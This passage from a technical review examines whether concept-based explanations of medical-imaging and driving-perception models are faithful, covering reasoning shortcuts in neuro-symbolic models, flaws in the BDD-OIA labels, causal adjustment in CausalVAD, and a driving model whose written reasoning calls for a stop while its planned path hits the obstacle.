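Other studies are more positive. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven studies in medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four, made little or no difference in two, and had an unclear effect in one. In *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, a chart of the model's findings raised residents' average AUC from 0.616 to 0.748, but experts' only from 0.966 to 0.975. The gain may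 come as much from the findings themselves as from the way the chart explained them.

Greater trust is beneficial only if the explanation is true. Nicolson and colleagues did not deliberately include misleading explanations in their study. The closest evidence they cite comes from outside imaging, where an explanation made clinicians' choices worse when a model recommended the wrong antidepressant. Doctors may find a false explanation harder to reject when the diagnosis is correct, because the outcome would give them no reason to check it. The dermatology study by Furby and colleagues was too small to show whether doctors would catch such cases.

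### Checks before clinical use

A hospital should first ask for the model's accuracy on untreated patients. For pneumothorax, this means reporting sensitivity separately for x-rays with and without chest drains. If a model finds 80% of untreated cases, the margin of error on that figure is about 16 percentage points with 25 patients and 8 with 100.

This needs labels that the public collections mostly lack. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a drain detector for CheXpert, tested it on only 60 images and discarded its uncertain predictions. For another collection, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) had hand-made drain labels for 3,709 x-rays with pneumothorax, but relied on a model's labels for x-rays without it. A few hundred x-rays that a radiologist has checked for drains, wires and text would be more useful than thousands of machine-made labels.

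The next check is to edit images. Adding a drain to an X-ray of a healthy chest, or ink to a photo of a harmless mole, should change neither the model's diagnosis nor any clinical concept score. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* also lists skin folds, rib edges and gas in the stomach among the common causes of false alarms, so the test should include them.

An examiner can run a broad search, such as VCR or a sparse autoencoder, to find shortcuts nobody has thought of. A clinician should then look at the images behind each leading concept before accepting its name, and the examiner should use an edited image to check any suspected shortcut. ICON could provide a second check on artefacts that the examiner has already labelled.

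Developers of concept models should also report how many correct diagnoses come with at least one false finding. Counting these requires concept labels from people who looked at the images, because labels taken from reports omit anything the radiologist didn't think worth mentioning.

A reader study should include some cases with a correct diagnosis and a deliberately false reason, and some with a wrong diagnosis and a plausible reason. If clinicians accept the false reasons as readily as the true ones, the hospital shouldn't count their review of the explanations as a safeguard.

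## What happens in driving perception

A car acts on its decision within a fraction of a second, so nobody has time to correct a concept score, whereas a radiologist can recheck an x-ray before anyone treats the patient. Concept explanations for driving are therefore mainly useful before a car goes on the road, when engineers check whether it stops for the right reasons, and after a crash, when investigators ask what the system detected. Both uses assume that "pedestrian" in the model's report refers to an actual pedestrian on the road.

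### Reasons for stopping and going

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced BDD-OIA, the main driving dataset in this research, in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 22,924 five-second dashcam clips that each showed more than five vehicles and at least five pedestrians or riders. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, going right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person". Models receive only the last frame of each clip.

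Xu and colleagues built a network that predicts actions and reasons side by side. Learning the reasons raised its average F1 score for actions from 0.632 to 0.718, but its average F1 score for the reasons themselves was only 0.208. Since both are outputs of the same network, the action doesn't have to depend on the reason given for it.

Later researchers treated the 21 reasons as concepts and linked them to the actions with written rules. A green light, moving traffic ahead or a clear road allows the car to move forward. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means it must stop, and a car that must stop can't move forward. Other rules link the concepts to each other. For example, the road is clear only if it has no obstacle.

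A model of this kind is called a neuro-symbolic predictor. It has a concept detector, like a CBM, but fixed rules replace the learned label predictor. Developers usually train it on the actions alone and rely on the rules to give the concepts their meaning. In DeepProbLog, a widely used system, the probability of action $y$ for image $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} u_K(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x) ,$$

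where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the detector gives to a combination of concepts $c$, and $u_K(y \mid c)$ is the probability of the action given those concepts under the rules $K$. Training raises this sum for the correct action. Every combination that leads to the correct action counts equally, whether or not it describes the road.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept detector that fits the training labels as well as any detector could but doesn't match the true concepts. Its driving example uses the rule "pedestrian or red light means stop". In a simplified version with only these two concepts, the car goes whenever neither is present.

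| On the road | Correct action | Predicted concepts that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |

In each row, any choice from the last column gives the correct action, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ mappings from true to predicted concepts get the action right in every scene. One is the true mapping and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. For example, a detector could report a red light in all three stopping scenes, swap the two concepts, or report both whenever either is present.

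Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for this count. Write $g$ for a true combination of concepts, $\alpha$ for a mapping from true to predicted concepts, and $\beta_K$ for the rules that turn concepts into an action. The number of mappings that fit is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g) \ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data} \,\big] .$$

The formula assumes that each image has exactly one true set of concepts and that these concepts determine the label. It counts only detectors that always give the same definite answer for the same concepts. The number of mappings that fit grows quickly with the number of concepts. With "green light" as a third concept that the rule never uses, 186,624 mappings fit if all eight combinations can occur.

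The count measures how many detectors would pass, but not how likely training is to produce each one. If a network already distinguishes people from traffic lights, the true mapping may be easier for it to learn than most of the others.

### An ambulance at a red light

A reasoning shortcut becomes dangerous when developers reuse the detector with different rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that is allowed to ignore a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. The table applies this rule to three detectors that would all have made perfect decisions under the original rule.

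| On the road in an emergency | Correct action | Detector reports every reason to stop as a red light | Detector swaps the two concepts | Detector reports both if either is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go: dangerous | go: dangerous | stop |
| Red light only | go | go | stop: needless | stop: needless |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | go: dangerous | stop | stop |

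Of the 27 mappings, 12 would always make the ambulance stop for pedestrians, and only four would give the right action in every emergency scene. The record on ordinary driving can't show which kind of detector the ambulance has.

Reasoning shortcuts also undermine formal verification, in which engineers try to prove that a system obeys a rule such as "always stop when there is a pedestrian on the road". Marconato and colleagues point out that such a proof relies on the model's own concept of a pedestrian. If the detector reports pedestrians as red lights, an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights can drive into people even though the proof is valid.

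A crash investigator could similarly be misled into thinking the system failed to see a pedestrian. If the system responded to the person but under the wrong concept name, the ambulance's log would show an emergency, a red light and no pedestrian. Training on more street scenes labelled only "stop" or "go" would not fix the naming error.

### What rules out the wrong mappings

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the detector. Changing any of them can exclude some mappings. The table shows how many of the 27 remain after each change, if the training data contain all four kinds of scene.

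| Added condition | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Different scenes must get different concepts | 6 |
| The model also learns the emergency rule | 4 |
| Pedestrians are labelled in every scene | 4 |
| Both concepts are labelled in every scene | 1 |
| Each score depends only on its own true concept | 1 |

Developers can train the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, so that different scenes get different concepts. But a detector that swaps pedestrians and red lights can still reconstruct the image, because the swap loses no information. Training the model on the emergency rule, or labelling pedestrians, leaves only mappings that are safe for the ambulance. These mappings can still differ in whether they output "red light" when there is also a pedestrian.

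The last condition, called disentanglement, needs no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues tested it on adding two handwritten digits, where the same network can read each digit separately. For each method, they trained models until 30 had almost perfect results. Although the training data included every pair of digits, 83% to 100% of these models had learned a reasoning shortcut without disentanglement, compared with none with it.

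But disentanglement also depends on the training data. When the models were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, their F1 scores were 85% to 99% for the sums and below 1% for the digits. Similarly, if pedestrians appear in driving data only at red lights, a model whose disentangled pedestrian detector never detects anyone would still predict every action correctly. Disentanglement is also harder with street scenes, where a detector usually has access to the whole frame.

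### Good actions from poor concepts

Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with and without concept labels on BDD-OIA. The entropy penalty in the table encourages the model to use all of a concept's values. The last row shows a CBM by Sawada and Nakamura with extra unnamed concepts.

| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, trained on actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Rules with entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
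| Rules with concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Rules with concept labels and entropy penalty | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Detector trained only on concept labels, rules added afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| CBM with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8% | 62.1% |

The model trained on actions alone chose actions better than the rule-based models with concept labels, but it predicted concepts much worse. For some actions, it predicted the same set of concepts whatever was on the road. Anyone choosing between these models by how well they chose actions would probably have picked one with poor explanations.

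Reasoning shortcuts don't explain all the errors, because even models trained on the concept labels scored only about 60%. Some labels are poor. In many frames where a left turn was possible, annotators marked as absent the concepts needed to justify it, and concept labels did not help the model there.

The CBM did well on both measures, which is encouraging for the use of bottlenecks in driving. But its explanation leaves out the unnamed concepts, and choosing permitted actions from a single frame is much easier than steering a car. For a safety check, developers should report accuracy for each concept separately, because an average over 21 concepts can be high even when the model fails on pedestrians.

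### Testing the ambulance in rendered scenes

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. It includes SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA with the same actions and concepts. A program picks an action, then a set of concepts that leads to it, and renders a matching 3D street scene. Researchers therefore know the true concepts exactly and can create combinations that rarely occur on real roads.

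The researchers trained five kinds of model on ordinary traffic rules and tested them on the ambulance's rules. Logic Tensor Networks apply the rules as a soft penalty during training. The CBM had concept labels for about 700 examples, covering nine safety-critical concepts. The ordinary network and the model built on CLIP have no concept scores, so the researchers used TCAV to extract concepts from them.

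| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Action F1, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Model built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the new rules. The score of the standard network, which had been the best on ordinary traffic, fell by half. Better concepts didn't always lead to better results. The CBM had the best concepts but the lowest ambulance score, partly because its linear label predictor was too simple for the task even before the rules changed. The CLIP model handled the change best despite having the lowest concept score, though TCAV may have added noise to its concepts.

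These scores are averages over actions, so they don't show how often an ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian. A safety test should count those cases separately from needless stops.

The benchmark also includes a program, countrss, that counts reasoning shortcuts before anyone trains a model. When the task was to tell whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts were yes, it found 192 shortcuts with one training example and 24 with every combination in the training data. Developers could use it to find ambiguous rules, but it can't analyse BDD-OIA, whose real images and labels don't meet its assumptions.

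### Making the model less sure of itself

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, accept that a model may confuse concepts and try to make it uncertain about the ones it confuses. BEARS trains several concept detectors, usually five to ten, one after another. Detector $t$ is trained to maximise

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big( p_t(C \mid x) \,\Big\Vert\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x) \Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big) .$$

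The first term rewards the correct action, the second rewards concept predictions that differ from the average of the detectors so far, and the third rewards uncertainty. The final model averages all the detectors. If one detector labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" and another labels both as "pedestrian", their average gives each concept a probability of 50%. If the detectors agree about green lights, the model remains confident about those.

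On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog without BEARS had an action F1 score of 72% and a concept F1 score of only 34%, yet its concept predictions had very high confidence. BEARS cut the calibration error for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts used to choose between going and stopping, BEARS cut the error from 0.75 to 0.14, while an ordinary ensemble of independently trained networks had an error of 0.62.

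An investigator who sees "pedestrian 50%, red light 50%" in a log at least knows not to trust either label. But the ambulance still can't use BEARS to determine whether it is facing a pedestrian or a red light. If the ambulance stops whenever a pedestrian is reasonably likely, it will also stop at every red light and lose the benefit of its exemption. BEARS also depends on its detectors learning different shortcuts. If they all learn the same one, their average will assign high confidence to the wrong concept.

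Uncertainty estimates from BEARS can show where labels would help most. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, concept accuracy rose above 90% when people labelled 50 objects chosen using these estimates. It levelled off at about 75% when the objects were chosen at random or using the original model's uncertainty.

### A few labelled examples as anchors

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labelled images to fix what each concept means. Their network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$. Averaging these lists over the labelled examples of a concept value gives a prototype, $m_c$. The probability that a new image shows concept value $c$ depends on its distance from each prototype:

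$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2)} .$$

The rules still train the network on images without concept labels, but the prototypes make it harder for a concept to drift away from its labelled examples. On a digit-addition task with one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score rose from 4% to 96%.

The results on real roads were much weaker. With 126 labelled frames from BDD-OIA, the concept F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.13 and 0.15. Concept collapse, the share of concept combinations that the model never uses, improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. The low starting F1 score isn't directly comparable with the 34% and 39% in the earlier studies, because Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave DeepProbLog a separate detector for each concept to match their own design.

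All 21 detectors received the same summary of the whole frame, so separating them did not stop the pedestrian detector from using the traffic light. Many concepts were also rare. Prototypes may still be a good way to reduce the number of labels needed, but a score of 0.16 is far too low to rely on these concepts in a safety check.

### Labels that already contain the decision

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also found a problem with the labels in BDD-OIA. They show two frames in which pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. In the first, the pedestrians were the only reason to stop, and annotators marked them as present. In the second, the light was also red, and annotators marked the pedestrians as absent because the car was stopping for the light.

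Xu and colleagues wanted the dataset to give reasons for actions, so the label records whether a pedestrian made the car stop, not whether one was there. Although every clip shows at least five pedestrians or riders, their table lists only 163 cases of "obstacle: person". The 5,255 cases listed for riders seem implausibly high, and the figure may belong in another row, but even together the two labels would cover less than a quarter of the clips.

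If annotators always followed this practice, a detector that learned their labels perfectly would correctly report a pedestrian or a red light when only one was present, but would report only the red light when both were. This mapping is one of the 26 reasoning shortcuts. In an emergency, an ambulance with this detector would cross a red light while people were on the crossing. Labels of this kind would teach the model a dangerous mapping, even though labelling every concept should rule out all the wrong ones.

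The labels also create a spurious concept correlation, because a pedestrian detector can only reproduce them by lowering its score when the traffic light is red. The majority-vote labels for birds had a similar flaw. Two frames are too few to show how common this labeling practice is, but they cast doubt on every concept score measured on BDD-OIA, including the 60% reached with concept labels.

In a crash investigation, a log entry of "no pedestrian" from a model trained this way could mean that the model didn't detect the person or that it treated something else as the reason to stop. Annotators should record separately whether a pedestrian is visible, whether they are in the car's path, and whether they are a reason to stop. They should also base these labels on the frame the model sees. One BDD-OIA frame is still labeled "rider" after the rider has moved away, probably because annotators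 had watched the whole clip.

### Objects that appear together

Many newer driving systems plan a path directly from camera images. Some, such as VAD, also identify objects and road features along the way, which people can inspect. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that correlations can mislead such a system at several stages. It may recognise pedestrians partly by nearby strollers, or traffic lights by nearby crosswalks, much as a detector can confuse an octagonal sign with the word "stop". If other cars mostly brake at intersections, the planner may learn to slow down for intersections instead of for braking cars. It could then brake at an empty intersection and react too late to a braking car elsewhere.

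Their remedy is based on a standard formula from causal inference. If $S$ is the evidence about an object, $Y$ is the model's output and $Z$ is the context, the adjusted probability is

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\, P(Z=z) .$$

Suppose strollers appear in 10% of scenes, and a blurred shape is a pedestrian 90% of the time when it is next to a stroller and 50% of the time otherwise. The adjusted probability is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 54\%$, whether or not the image contains a stroller. The adjustment removes the shortcut but also discards useful evidence, since strollers usually have someone pushing them.

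CausalVAD approximates this adjustment inside the network. It groups the network's internal representations of training scenes into 19 clusters and treats the clusters as the contexts. The clusters have no names that an expert could check, unlike the concepts in the causal graphs discussed earlier. The table compares CausalVAD with the small version of VAD it builds on.

| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
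|---|---|---|
| Average path error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Path error when turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Path error with the car's speed set to zero in the input | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Successful drives in a simulator that reacts to the car | 14.2% | 19.4% |

The planning results are clearly better, but they don't show that the pedestrian detector stopped relying on strollers. Adjusting only the object and map scores reduced the collision rate to 0.26%, while adjusting only the later stages reduced it to 0.19%. Much of the gain could therefore have come without any change in how the system recognises objects. Removing the car's own speed multiplied the path error by about nine in both systems, so both still depend heavily on it.

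An examiner could check the object names by editing strollers out of test images and seeing whether the pedestrian scores change. Written explanations need similar checks. In one scene that Tang and colleagues show, a planner that uses a language model slows down safely when another car cuts in. The decision is unjustified because the planner's explanation wrongly cites too little clearance under an overpass.

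### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

A driving model can also detect the right thing but fail to act on it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They created pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane.

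A linear probe on the model's visual activations detected the obstacle almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. At distances of 8 to 12 metres, the model produced such paths in every scene. It often braked, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

To find out what the plan depended on, Cercola and colleagues changed one input at a time. Write $q(o, e)$ for the distribution of paths that the model plans from images $o$ and recent motion $e$. The influence of a hazard is

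$$\Delta(e) = D\big( q(o_{\text{hazard}}, e),\; q(o_{\text{clear}}, e) \big) ,$$

where $D$ measures how different the two distributions are. In practice they used simpler measures, such as how far the planned path moved. On real driving clips, removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. Swapping the written reasoning for that of another scene had the smallest effect of all.

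In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead, raised the share of written explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%. The length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres. An investigator who read "stop for the vehicle ahead" in the log could wrongly conclude that the model had planned to stop.

The failure occurred in continuous driving as well as in single plans. When the model drove through 24 reconstructed scenes, adding a stationary car raised the share of drives with a front collision from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking would still have been enough to avoid a collision at the point where the model failed to respond.

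Accurate probes can detect the wrong thing, so a further experiment by Cercola and colleagues gives better evidence than the AUC. They estimated the obstacle's position from the model's activations and used the estimate during planning to push each path away from the obstacle, without retraining the model. At locations they had not used to develop the estimate, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. The activations therefore contained enough information to avoid most of these collisions.

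This study tested only one model, with simulated obstacles. It still shows that a safety check needs to test whether removing a hazard changes the plan, as well as whether the model can detect the hazard.

### The missing evidence from cars in service

None of these studies examined a system in regular use on public roads. Recordings of ordinary driving can also miss important failures. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, and only 2.5% of its planned paths hit the object. But most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. Human drivers rarely have to brake hard for something in their lane, so such recordings contain few examples of it.

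Crash records alone wouldn't show how often deployed cars make correct but unjustified decisions either. A car that stops for a pedestrian because it reports a red light leaves nothing to investigate until the rules or the surroundings change. Researchers would need concept scores and video from a random sample of ordinary stops, and people to label what was visible without seeing the model's output.

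After a crash, investigators would need the camera images, the car's recent motion, the concept scores, any written reasoning and the planned path, all with matching timestamps. They would also need the exact version of the software to rerun it with a pedestrian edited out of the images or the traffic light changed. If the plan stayed the same without the pedestrian, the pedestrian score had no influence on it, regardless of what the log recorded.

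Before approving a system, a regulator could require a separate test on scenes where concepts that usually appear together don't, such as people crossing on a green light or an empty road at a red light. The test would need many scenes of each kind, because a system that makes no mistakes in 300 independent scenes of one kind could still have a true failure rate as high as 1% on them, at the 95% confidence level.
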